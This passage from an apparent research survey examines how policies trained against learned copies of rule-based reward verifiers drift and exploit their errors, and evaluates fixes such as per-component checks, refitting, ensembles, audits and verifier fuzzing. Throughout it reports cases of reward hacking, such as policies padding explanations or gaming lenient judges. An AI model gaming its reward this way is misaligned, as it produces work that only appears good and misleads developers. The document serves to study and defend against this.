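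They then tested whether this was enough to explain the results. At each step of the search, they predicted a range for the generated molecules' control scores from those of held-out molecules with similar optimised scores. The actual control scores never fell below that range. In two further tasks, where they had arranged for the forests to agree on held-out molecules, the gap largely disappeared.

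Langevin and colleagues accept that generators may still exploit errors, because finding an adequate explanation without exploitation doesn't rule exploitation out. The two further tasks don't settle this either, because the team also started the generators from different molecules than Renz and colleagues used. A comparison with held-out molecules also provides little evidence about generated molecules that score higher than any held-out one.

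Even if Langevin and colleagues are right, the chosen molecules are still overrated, which is an instance of the winner's curse. But on their account, a developer could have found the problem before running the search. The forests had similar overall accuracy, measured by AUC, and disagreed most about the molecules they scored highest. Checking the top-scoring held-out molecules would have shown this, although the datasets contained only 40 to 140 active molecules each, so few real ones scored high enough to check.

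## Does checking each reward component separately predict robustness?

If a learned reward model's total score correlates with the rule-based verifier's total at 0.95, the model may have learned every component fairly well, or it may have learned most of them perfectly and missed one altogether. Checking the correlation for each component separately distinguishes these cases.

Some real composite scores depend so heavily on one component that the others need separate checks. Speech engineers often report three composites: CSIG for distortion of the voice, CBAK for background noise and COVL for overall quality. Each is a weighted sum of PESQ and other measurements. de Oliveira and colleagues calculated that PESQ accounts for 59.2% of the variance in CSIG, 69.0% in CBAK and 91.1% in COVL. If the terms varied independently, a copy of COVL that reproduced PESQ exactly and ignored everything else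 would correlate with the real COVL at √0.911, or about 0.95. A developer who checked the other terms separately would immediately see that the copy ignored them.

A composite score for optimised outputs can also hide a failing term. On matched recordings, the version of SB-SGMSE+ trained with a high weight on PESQ scored slightly higher on CBAK than the version trained without PESQ (3.73 against 3.64). But its signal-to-noise ratio, which is one of the terms in CBAK, was only 5.5 decibels, compared with 10.2 for the version trained without PESQ.

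A bad result on one component is informative, but some small calculations show that good results on every component are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem.

### A penalty that the check can't score

Suppose R = A + B − P, where A and B each have a variance of 1 and P is a penalty of 10 for a forbidden system call, which one program in 1,000 makes. All three vary independently. The copy reproduces A and B exactly and ignores P. The variance of P is 10² × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.1, so

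corr(R̂, R) = √(2/2.1) ≈ 0.98.

The correlation for P is undefined because the copy never applies a penalty, so the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. Statistical software often returns a missing value in this case, and a developer who averages the remaining correlations gets 1.0.

An undefined correlation does not reliably indicate a bad copy, because even a perfect copy can produce one. A held-out sample of 512 programs contains no forbidden call about 60% of the time, and the correlation is then undefined because the rule's own penalty is constant.

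If making the call raises A by 1, a policy that always makes it gains 1 on R̂ and loses 9 on R.

### Errors that add up

Suppose a reward is the sum of five independent components, each with variance 1. The copy's value for each component is the true value plus an error that has variance v and is unrelated to the true values. For each component, the correlation between the copy's value and the true value is 1/√(1 + v), so a correlation of 0.95 means v is about 0.108.

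If the five errors are independent, the true total has a variance of 5 and the total error has a variance of 5v. The correlation for the total is also 0.95. If the copy instead makes the same error on all five components, the total error is five times as large as each one and has a variance of 25v, or 2.7. The correlation for the total is then

√(5/7.7) ≈ 0.81,

although all five component correlations are still 0.95. With 20 components it would be 0.56.

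When one network predicts every reward component from the same features, the component scores are likely to share errors. For example, the network might overrate long, confident replies on accuracy, completeness and clarity.

### Components that trade off

Two components can also pull against each other. Suppose that thoroughness and brevity each have a variance of 1 and correlate at −0.9, and that the copy matches each at 0.95 with independent errors. The variance of the true total is only 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, while the errors contribute 2v, or 0.216. The correlation for the total is

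√(0.2/0.416) ≈ 0.69.

Most of what the copy gets right cancels out, while its errors remain. In the earlier Gaussian model, best-of-16 would then gain about 1.2 standard deviations of R, whereas a developer might expect 1.7 from a correlation of 0.95.

The correlation for the total can also be higher than for either component. It would be 0.97 if the two components correlated at +0.9. Optimisation may well push towards the harmful case, though. Early in training a policy can often improve both components together, but after the easy gains, improving one may require giving up some of the other.

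The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues needs the correlation for the total, so a developer can't apply it using component correlations alone.

### A penalty at a fifth of its size

Correlation ignores scale. If the rule subtracts 10 for a forbidden call and the copy subtracts 2, the correlation for that component is exactly 1.0 in any sample that includes programs with and without the call. If the call also earns 3 points on other components, making it lowers the rule's total reward R by 7 but raises the copy's total R̂ by 1, so a policy trained on the copy will learn to make the call.

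Shrinking one component of the reward changes how much of it the policy will give up for the others. Dividing the whole reward by five would not cause this problem, because the ranking of outputs would stay the same. Learned reward models fitted by squared error are prone to shrinking individual components, because they shrink uncertain predictions and rare penalties are hard to predict.

### Verifiers with one known fault each

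*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* comes close to testing what happens when one part of a reward goes wrong. Its tasks use security policies that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A language model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 possible situations, a program can work out exactly which features mattered.

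The true reward is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that mattered, and recall is the share of a complete reason that the explanation cites. The team built seven verifiers, each with a fault in one stage of the scoring, and tested them on prepared explanations of known quality. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each verifier for 150 steps and tracked the true reward, which started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two runs.

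| Fault in the verifier | Selection error before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses an outdated policy | 0.02–0.04 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Ignores precision | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
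| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Every verifier with a selection error below 0.1 improved the policy, and every one above 0.1 made it worse. The verifier that ignores precision most resembles a copy with a missing component. It measured recall perfectly, so a correlation check on recall would have given 1.0. The policy trained with it learned to cite more features, 7.4 on average instead of 6.1, and its reported reward reached the maximum during training.

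The direction of the errors mattered as well. The team fitted the loss of true reward, relative to training on the exact reward, as

loss ≈ β · s · u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differed. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrated explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrated them.

The team fitted this formula after the first set of runs, so its close fit to those runs is not a prediction. They did make predictions before repeating the experiment with different software and models. Overrating was again more harmful, by a factor of 3.2, though the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. Both constants were less than a third as large as before. The audit can therefore help a developer choose between verifiers, but it can't forecast how much a bad one will reduce reward.

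Whether a reward component appears to overrate or underrate outputs also depends on which outputs the developer tests. The language-model judge gave the policy's first explanations an average of 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731, and the team informally expected the policy to exploit it. The same judge slightly underrated the prepared explanations and made few errors in ranking them. Training the policy against this judge did no measurable harm.

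A test on real security policies that the models had never seen shows why a developer should look at components even when the total is exact. A model trained on the verifier that checks only sufficiency cited nearly every feature. It had the highest F1 score, with a recall of 0.965, but its precision of 0.702 was tied for the lowest of any model.

These verifiers are programs with deliberate faults rather than trained networks. The experiment shows how a fault in one part of a reward can spread through training, but it doesn't test whether a correlation check would have found it.

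### Rubrics with many criteria

Some rewards have a different set of components for every prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model judged whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A reference panel of three stronger models judged the same criteria, so the team could compare the judge with the panel on each one. Neither the judge nor the panel is a program, so this is only an analogy for copying a rule.

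Before training, the researchers measured how often each judge agreed with the panel's majority on answers from the starting policy. During training, they looked at criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and counted how many of these credits all three panel members rejected.

| Judge and subject | Agreement before training | Wrong credits, as a share of all judgements | New credits the panel rejected during training |
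|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no trend |

Agreement before training correctly predicted which judge would do worse, though two judges that differ this much are easy to rank. It gave little indication of how large the problem would be. Wrong credits made up about a tenth of the weaker judge's medical judgements, but by the end of training they made up nearly two thirds of its new credits. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

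Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the answer contained only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related topic or idea in place of the exact claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A developer could probably have found these weaknesses in advance by giving the judge answers that meet only half of a criterion, but an agreement rate pooled over all criteria doesn't reveal them.

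Judging each criterion accurately did not guarantee better answers. In the medical run with the stronger judge, panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they did not. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should include and 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more incorrect claims. As with PESQ, the rule differed from what the designer wants.

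### When the easy components rise

A model's scores on the easiest components can improve while its score on the important one hardly moves, even when every component is exact. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion language models, which write code by gradually filling in masked tokens. Their reward combined up to five components: whether a program could extract code from the reply, whether the code parsed, a score from the code checker Pylint, similarity to a reference solution, and the share of tests passed. The format and syntax scores rose quickly and levelled off, while the test score stayed low and noisy. Adding more components raised the total reward but did little to improve the test score.

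The combined rewards lowered DiffuCoder's score but raised Dream-Coder's on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. DiffuCoder solved 14.9% of the problems after training with tests as the only reward, and 8.4% to 10.8% with the combined rewards. Dream-Coder solved 3.6% with tests alone and 3.9% to 11.1% with the combined rewards.

Ouyang and colleagues warn that easy components can dominate a composite reward. Their graphs of the total reward are weak evidence for this, because GRPO-style training only compares replies within a group. A component's influence therefore depends on how much its score varies within the group. If every reply in a group has a format score of 1, for example, the format component has no influence.

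A high correlation between the learned and rule-based total rewards can hide a component that the learned model copies poorly. Suppose an easy component has a variance of 4 and the copy matches it exactly, while a hard, independent component has a variance of 1 and the copy's version, also with a variance of 1, correlates with it at only 0.5. The correlation for the total is then 4.5/5 = 0.9. Once the policy has mastered the easy component, only the hard one still varies, and the correlation falls to 0.5 even though the copy is no less accurate. Checking each component at the start would have revealed the 0.5 correlation.

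*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a similar imbalance in prompt optimisation. One prompt change raised the score for matching the expected rationale from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the rationale's wording, but did not improve precision at identifying defects.

### The nearest experiments with copied components

A literature search found no study that measured how well a learned reward model matched each component of a composite rule and then optimised hard against that model. Research on self-driving cars comes closest.

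NAVSIM is a driving benchmark in which a program simulates four seconds of a planned path and scores it on nine components. Four safety components, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, multiply a weighted average of the other five, so a single serious violation can reduce the score to zero. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network to copy each component and combined the predictions with the benchmark's own formula. An existing planner, DiffusionDrive, proposed 20 paths for each scene. The copies chose one, and the real program scored it.

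| | Planner's own choice | Copies' choice | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 88.3 | 89.7 | 95.9 |
| Avoiding collisions | 98.2 | 98.4 | 99.8 |
| Staying on the road | 96.3 | 97.5 | 99.3 |
| Progress | 87.4 | 88.2 | 98.2 |
| Lane keeping | 97.0 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The copies achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement in the total. Lane keeping got worse, although the real formula might also reward that trade. Best-of-20 selection applies only mild optimisation pressure. Li and colleagues did not publish component correlations to compare with these results. The nine networks share no weights, but the planner gives them all the same description of the scene. If that description omits a pedestrian, several copies could be wrong together.

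Checking individual components did help improve the copies. Planners rarely propose paths that only just break a rule, so Li and colleagues created some by shifting a human driver's path towards the edge of the road or the car in front. With a second planner, MeanFuser, these examples reduced the share of choices that failed a safety component from 3.70% to 3.35%. The same number of randomly altered paths had almost no effect on safety. On their own, the examples near the road's edge produced the full improvement in staying on the road.

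Rare failures like these account for much of the lost score. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), the paths a learned scorer chose averaged 94.93 on an earlier version of the driving score, while the best available paths averaged 99.61. Only 2.27% of the chosen paths scored zero, but they must account for at least 40% of the difference, because a much better path was available in nearly all of those cases.

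Other teams also copy each component of a driving score separately. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes a scorer with separate outputs for aspects such as safety and comfort, so developers can change the weight of each output without retraining the scorer. A correlation measured with one set of weights does not carry over to another. Stronger optimisation is also possible with methods such as TOAD, which *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) mentions and which searches for paths with a high predicted driving score.

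In *Reinforcement Learning with a Bilevel World-Model Architecture for Scan-Order Optimisation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised harder but checked only the total reward, not its separate components. They wanted to find the best order for a laser to deposit tracks of metal. A physical simulation calculates warping, plastic strain and surface stress, and a formula prioritises them in that order, so low stress can't compensate for severe warping. The team trained a model to copy the resulting reward, froze it and used it to train a policy.

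On held-out orders, the copy's rank correlation with the true reward was 0.88. On the 32 policy-generated orders that the copy scored highest, its correlation with the simulated results was 0.28. Some of this drop is expected, because the selected orders all had high predicted scores and a narrow range lowers correlation. With only 32 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

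The team ran the simulation on eight orders for each number of tracks and ranked them against earlier simulations.

| Tracks | Held-out rank correlation | Best rank among the policy's eight orders |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.82 | 6 of 78 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 2 of 78 |
| 24 | 0.84 | 134 of 190 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 147 of 206 |

Judged by correlation, the copy looked most accurate for 40 tracks, where the policy did worst, so the correlation did not predict the policy's poor results. The best of eight orders drawn at random from the earlier 206 would rank about 23rd on average. The copy may not be the only cause, because those 206 included orders found by a previous optimiser, and long sequences are harder for a policy to learn.

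Checking components separately would have been difficult here. Only 20 of the 552 simulated orders exceeded the safety limit for plastic strain, so the 138 held-out orders would have contained about five of these. A correlation for that limit would have depended on those few cases.

### What a better check would include

For rare penalties, developers can create the cases they need. Collecting 30 natural examples of an event that occurs once in 1,000 outputs takes about 30,000 outputs. It takes much less work to add the violation to ordinary outputs and score both versions with the rule and the copy. If the rule's score falls by 10 and the copy's stays the same, the copy has not learned the penalty. If the copy's score falls by 2, it has learned the penalty at the wrong scale. For common components, developers can also detect a wrong scale from the slope of a line fitted to the copy's scores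 against the rule's.

The sign of the error, R̂ − R, matters most among outputs that the learned model scores highly. A developer can take the top few percent of outputs by R̂ and average the error for each component.

To detect shared errors, the developer has to keep the errors for each output together. If eᵢ is the error on component i and wᵢ its weight, the variance of the total error is

Var(Σ wᵢeᵢ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ).

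Checking each component separately measures only the terms with i = j, which make up a fifth of the total in the example with five shared errors. The formula doesn't apply when components multiply, as in the driving score. A developer can instead replace one exact component at a time with its learned copy and see how often the chosen output changes, then repeat the test with all the components replaced at once.

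These tests still use outputs that the developer thought to include. A short trial run of best-of-N or reinforcement learning produces the outputs that optimisation favours, and the rule can then score them component by component. The developer should compare average scores as well as correlations, because correlations can miss exploitation. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that the correlation between substitute and true rewards was lower after training but still high, even though the trained policies were exploiting the substitute.

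When no trusted score is available for the new outputs, a possible substitute is a measure Mahmoud and colleagues tried that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell without the rubric. A shrinking difference suggests that the policy has learned to meet the criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 training steps of it. The measure can suggest when to stop training, but it can't identify which criterion the policy is exploiting. When the rule can still score the outputs, its component scores identify the failing component and provide new examples for refitting.

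## What reduces drift, and what does it cost?

The most direct way to reduce drift is to refit the reward model to new verifier results. But a developer who built the model to avoid running the verifier then has to keep running it, so the usefulness of refitting depends largely on how few runs are enough.

### Refitting on a tenth of the outputs

Reddy M and Karmakar tried this in their MBPP experiment, alongside the run in which a frozen copy ruined the policy. They trained the policy against the same ridge regression for 25 steps, then ran the real tests on 10% of the programs it had written during those steps. They refitted the regression on the results and continued training with the new version. They did this 15 times. A control run used the same schedule and number of labels, but a language model estimated the test results without running the programs.

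| Reward during training | Final R̂ | Final R | KL divergence from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.615 | 0.063 | 1.35 |
| Copy refitted on a language model's estimates | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.443 |
| Copy refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.096 |
| Real tests | 0.460 | 0.460 | – |

Refitting on test results preserved 86% of the final reward reached by training on real tests, while running about a tenth as many tests. Refitting on the language model's estimates was also much better than not refitting, even though those estimates were off by 0.321 on average.

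All four runs used a single random seed, so the difference of 0.109 between the two refitted runs could partly be luck. Refitting also seems to have done more to prevent harm than to improve the policy. The frozen copy's average score was 0.442 at the start, and because the pair had fitted it to the untrained policy's programs, that policy's true average was probably similar. The refitted run ended at 0.397. Its policy had also moved much less than the one trained on the frozen copy, perhaps because a reward that keeps changing gives less consistent guidance. No run tested whether a frozen copy with a much stronger KL penalty would have done as well.

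The evidence is stronger in the toy domains, where the pair could average over many tasks. In the small domain, they used the copy to select 32 programs from a fresh pool of 512, scored these with the rule and added them to the training data. After ten rounds, the program the copy ranked highest scored 0.306 under the rule, up from 0.154. With a frozen copy, the score fell to 0.125.

In the larger domain, refitting cut the gap opened by step-by-step searches from 0.26–0.28 to 0.04 or less, including for a search that detected each refit and moved to programs unlike any the rule had scored. But in that search R rose only from 0.206 to 0.279, while searches guided by the rule itself reached 0.59 to 0.68. The refitted copy no longer overrated the programs much, but it was still a poor guide to better ones. Another search gained nothing in R at first because it kept comparing new programs with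 a score from before the refit. Refitting a copy during a search therefore also requires rescoring the current best output.

### Which outputs should the rule score?

It makes sense to label the copy's own top choices, since optimisation keeps those outputs. In the larger toy domain, 300 labels on the copy's top choices improved best-of-N more than 3,000 labels on random programs did. Labelling the programs on which three copies disagreed most was hardly better than labelling at random.

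This advantage disappeared on real code, where one copy had to score solutions to many unfamiliar problems. After 720 labels on its own top choices, the copy's selections scored 0.147 times as high as the rule's, averaged over different values of N, compared with 0.170 after 720 random labels. Reddy M and Karmakar checked whether the copy was too weak to choose useful examples, or whether its choices covered too little, but the results supported neither explanation. They suspect that correcting the scores of a few selected programs distorts the copy's ranking of the rest, but they have not tested this.

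They also hoped to use the refits to detect drift. At each one they averaged the absolute error |R̂ − R| over the newly scored programs, expecting it to be large when the gap between the average scores was large. The rank correlation between the two was 0.06, though with only 15 refits the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. A simpler problem is that the absolute error can be large when the gap is zero. If half the programs pass and the copy gives all of them 0.5, the average absolute error is 0.5. Averaging the signed difference R̂ − R would estimate the gap directly, as long as the scored programs are a random sample.

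Repairs that required fewer resources did worse. Recalibrating scores with an increasing curve can't change which output best-of-N selects. Showing a language-model judge a list of its past mistakes raised its average error on the programs it selected from 0.352 to 0.397. A small network-free predictor, trained on real test results to correct the judge's score using features of the code, lowered the error to 0.146. Neither the list nor the predictor improved the selections, but there was little room for improvement, since the uncorrected judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of 40 problems.

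### Keeping the rule in the reward, or at the end

SWE-RM's combined reward runs the tests on every attempt, and the hybrid maths verifier runs its rule on every answer. Both limit the effect of the learned model's errors, but neither reduces the number of calls to the rule. They help developers who want finer or more lenient scores than the rule gives, not those whose rule is too slow.

Using the rule on only some training steps saves calls but gives weaker protection. Gupta and Joshi summarise a test of this from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, in which the policy could exploit errors planted in a checker. With an exact checker on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse took an exact checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the error. Refitting needed fewer calls on MBPP, though the tasks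 are too different for a direct comparison. This may be because a refit changes the reward for every later step, while an exact check corrects it only for the current one.

A final gate needs far fewer calls to the rule, because the copy ranks all the candidates and the rule scores only the top few. In the earlier example, the copy overrates one output in 10,000 by five standard deviations. With 100,000 candidates, about ten come from the overrated region, and the copy's first choice has an average R of 0.1. If the rule scores the copy's top 20, the list almost always includes the best ordinary candidate, and the average R of the final choice rises to about 4.4. This takes 20 calls to the rule instead of the 100,000 needed to score every candidate.

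But a gate can only accept or reject the outputs that the policy produces. After the collapse on MBPP, few of those programs would have been worth accepting.

A gate can also be part of training. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that treats the policy's most common answer as correct only when the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of it. In one comparison, the method averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, against 35.56 for training with the true answers. This suggests that an exact check can make an unreliable source of reward usable, although the source here was a majority vote rather than a copy of a rule.

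### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty needs no calls to the rule, but it restrains good changes as well as bad ones, and the right strength depends on errors the developer hasn't seen. In the one-in-10,000 example, loosening the penalty modestly eliminated over half the gain. The frozen-copy run on MBPP collapsed despite a small KL penalty.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured how much a stronger penalty limits the policy's improvement. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the source of true scores, and flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model of 44 million parameters, overoptimisation stopped only when the penalty coefficient reached 0.2, and at that strength the policy improved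 significantly less.

Keeping a policy conservative early in training may do harm later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that learn first from stored data and then from fresh outputs scored by a reward model. Keeping the policy closer to its reference in the first stage made reward hacking worse in the second. This happened because the reward model made errors on unfamiliar outputs, and it contradicts the usual assumption that a more conservative policy is safer.

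### Ensembles of copies

Coste and colleagues' main proposal was to train several copies and be wary of outputs on which they disagree. They trained five from the same pretrained network on the same data, with different random seeds. The reward was then either the lowest of the five scores or

mean score − λ · (variance of the scores),

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. With either reward, best-of-N showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 candidates. Taking the plain average was not enough when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken copy can still raise an average. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rewards reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. That is a twentieth of what the single copy needed.

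Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models work less well when their members share a pretraining run. They pretrained five networks with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data but disagreed about optimised outputs, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning still beat single models.

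Some failures occurred with every ensemble because all the reward models made the same errors. Policies trained for factual summaries produced summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality produced ones that were too long.

A formula in Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shows how much shared errors matter. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

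σ² · (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

For five models with ρ = 0.5, this is 0.6σ², so the typical error shrinks by only 23%. With 100 models it is still 0.505σ². Five such models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar measurement, in which nine leading language-model judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

Disagreement can't reveal the shared part of the error. Suppose output x has true score q(x) and model j gives it q(x) + eⱼ(x). For any function h,

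q + eⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h),

so the same scores fit a world where the truth is q + h and every model's error is smaller by h. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding a shared error takes outside information, such as an exact verifier, or further assumptions.

Reward models that imitate the same verifier are likely to share errors, because they usually learn from the same scored outputs. If none of those outputs makes a forbidden system call, all five models in an ensemble will probably miss the penalty for it. An ensemble of five needs no extra calls to the verifier, but it takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single model.

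### Audits during training

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a similar limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automatic checks). It applies even to methods that use the whole record of a training run. Suppose a verifier accepts answers A and B to a problem, but only one is right. The policy receives the same rewards whichever one it is, so the outputs, scores, probabilities and gradients in the logs follow the same distribution. A method that uses only this record must therefore act the same way in both cases, so if it makes B rarer when B is wrong, it also makes B rarer when B is right.

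This holds for a KL penalty or any other restraint that depends only on the policy and the verifier. It also holds when the verifier is a learned copy of a rule and the rule defines what is correct. Even with careful logs of R̂, a developer can't, in general, tell which high-scoring outputs the rule would reject.

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted responses are really correct. Let p_G be the probability of a correct response and p_H the probability of a wrong one that the verifier accepts. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so the total probability of acceptance is p = p_G + p_H. Ordinary training moves the policy's weights along g, the gradient of p. If h is the gradient of p_H, estimated from the audits, they add the step

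u = −λ · ( h − (h·g/‖g‖²) g ).

Subtracting the component of h along g keeps the extra step from changing how fast p grows, so any fall the step causes in p_H is matched by an equal rise in p_G. The guarantee requires audits that cover every kind of wrong response the policy produces, and a λ large enough to outweigh the reward's effect.

One test of auditing used a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

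The small loss from auditing only a quarter is encouraging, but the task makes auditing easy. Copying the hint was the obvious way to cheat, and the policy had already learned from examples of wrong responses that were accepted before reinforcement learning began, so even a small sample would contain many of them. A random audit could miss a rare or new exploit for some time. The proof also leaves out correct outputs that the verifier rejects, although learned copies usually make both kinds of error. No one appears to have compared this correction with refitting on the same number of labels.

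The effect of an audit depends on which errors it removes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that two repairs that remove the same number of errors from a verifier can produce policies whose true accuracy differs by up to 38 percentage points. The study varies how many prompts share the same wrong but accepted answer. Roughly, such an answer spreads if it earns reward more often than the policy's average response does. An answer accepted on 30% of prompts would then spread in a policy that passes 20% of the time and fade in one that passes 50%. Counting a learned verifier's errors on a held-out set doesn't show whether the same wrong answer is accepted on many prompts, so a developer with few labels should look for such answers first.

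### Searching for failures before training

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of strange inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to reward programs. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for maths answers, tool calls (structured messages that tell software what to do) and short programs. The fuzzer altered outputs in ways that should make them fail, such as stating the right number in passing and then giving a different final answer. It then listed the cases that the faulty checker accepted but a stricter one rejected.

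The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. As checks were added one at a time, the rate of wrong acceptances for code fell from 55% to 26% when the checker stopped treating printed text as a result, and to zero on these cases when hidden tests were added. Using only the rewards, a simple search found an exploit in the faulty maths checker within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all of them. This search chose from a fixed list of templates, so a real policy might take much longer.

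On 60 wrong answers, an existing open-source maths checker accepted ten that failed Ray's stricter requirements. A stricter replacement accepted none of them, but it could read 76% of all answers, compared with 90% for the existing checker.

When a reward model is a learned copy of a rule, the rule can replace the strict checker. A developer would search for outputs that R̂ scores highly, run the rule on the highest-scoring ones, and add those that fail to the training data. COMs search in a similar way but don't run the rule.

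Ray did not train a language model against the repaired checkers, but Gupta and Joshi describe a similar experiment with a language-model judge. The judge's developers searched for short texts that it wrongly approved, and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrong approvals fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. A new search still found texts that fooled the repaired judge 9% to 31% of the time, so a long training run may find failures that one round of fuzzing did not remove.

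### Not copying at all

The simplest way to avoid drift is to use no learned reward model. DeepSeek-AI did this for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because it had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already recommended rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation. Earlier in 2024, for *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, the company had preferred a reward model trained to predict test results over using the results directly.

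DeepSeek-AI did not publish a matched comparison for reasoning tasks, so its explanation is based on experience rather than measurement. It also limited its use of preference models to the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Using the rule removes R̂ − R entirely but leaves the rule's own errors, and it's only possible where a rule can run.

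### Counting calls to the rule

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. The table shows how often each approach would call the rule in a run of that size.

| Approach | Calls to the rule during training |
|---|---|
| Rule as the reward, alone or combined with a copy | 5.3 million |
| Rule on every second step, copy on the rest | 2.7 million |
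| Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs | up to 1.3 million |
| Refitting on 10% of outputs | 0.5 million |
| Frozen copy with a KL limit or an ensemble | none |

Every approach that uses a learned copy of the verifier also needs scored outputs before training starts. Reddy M and Karmakar used 1,600, and SWE-RM used about 100,000. Fuzzing adds some verifier calls at this stage, and a final gate adds a few for each answer after training.

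Never running the rule, as in the last row, saves little and leaves no way to tell whether the KL limit is tight enough or when to stop. Running it on 500 random outputs at each of 50 checkpoints takes 25,000 calls, under 0.5% of the outputs, and measures the average R at each checkpoint to within about 0.04. That would have been more than enough to detect the collapse on MBPP.

Whether 5.3 million calls are practical depends on how long the rule takes to run. At a millisecond each, they take an hour and a half on one processor, so a learned copy saves too little time to matter. At five minutes each, they take about 50 machine-years, and refitting the copy on a tenth of the outputs still takes five. Many machines can share the work, which shortens the wait. DeepSeek-AI also ran its slower checks while the policy was generating other outputs, which avoided most of the delay.
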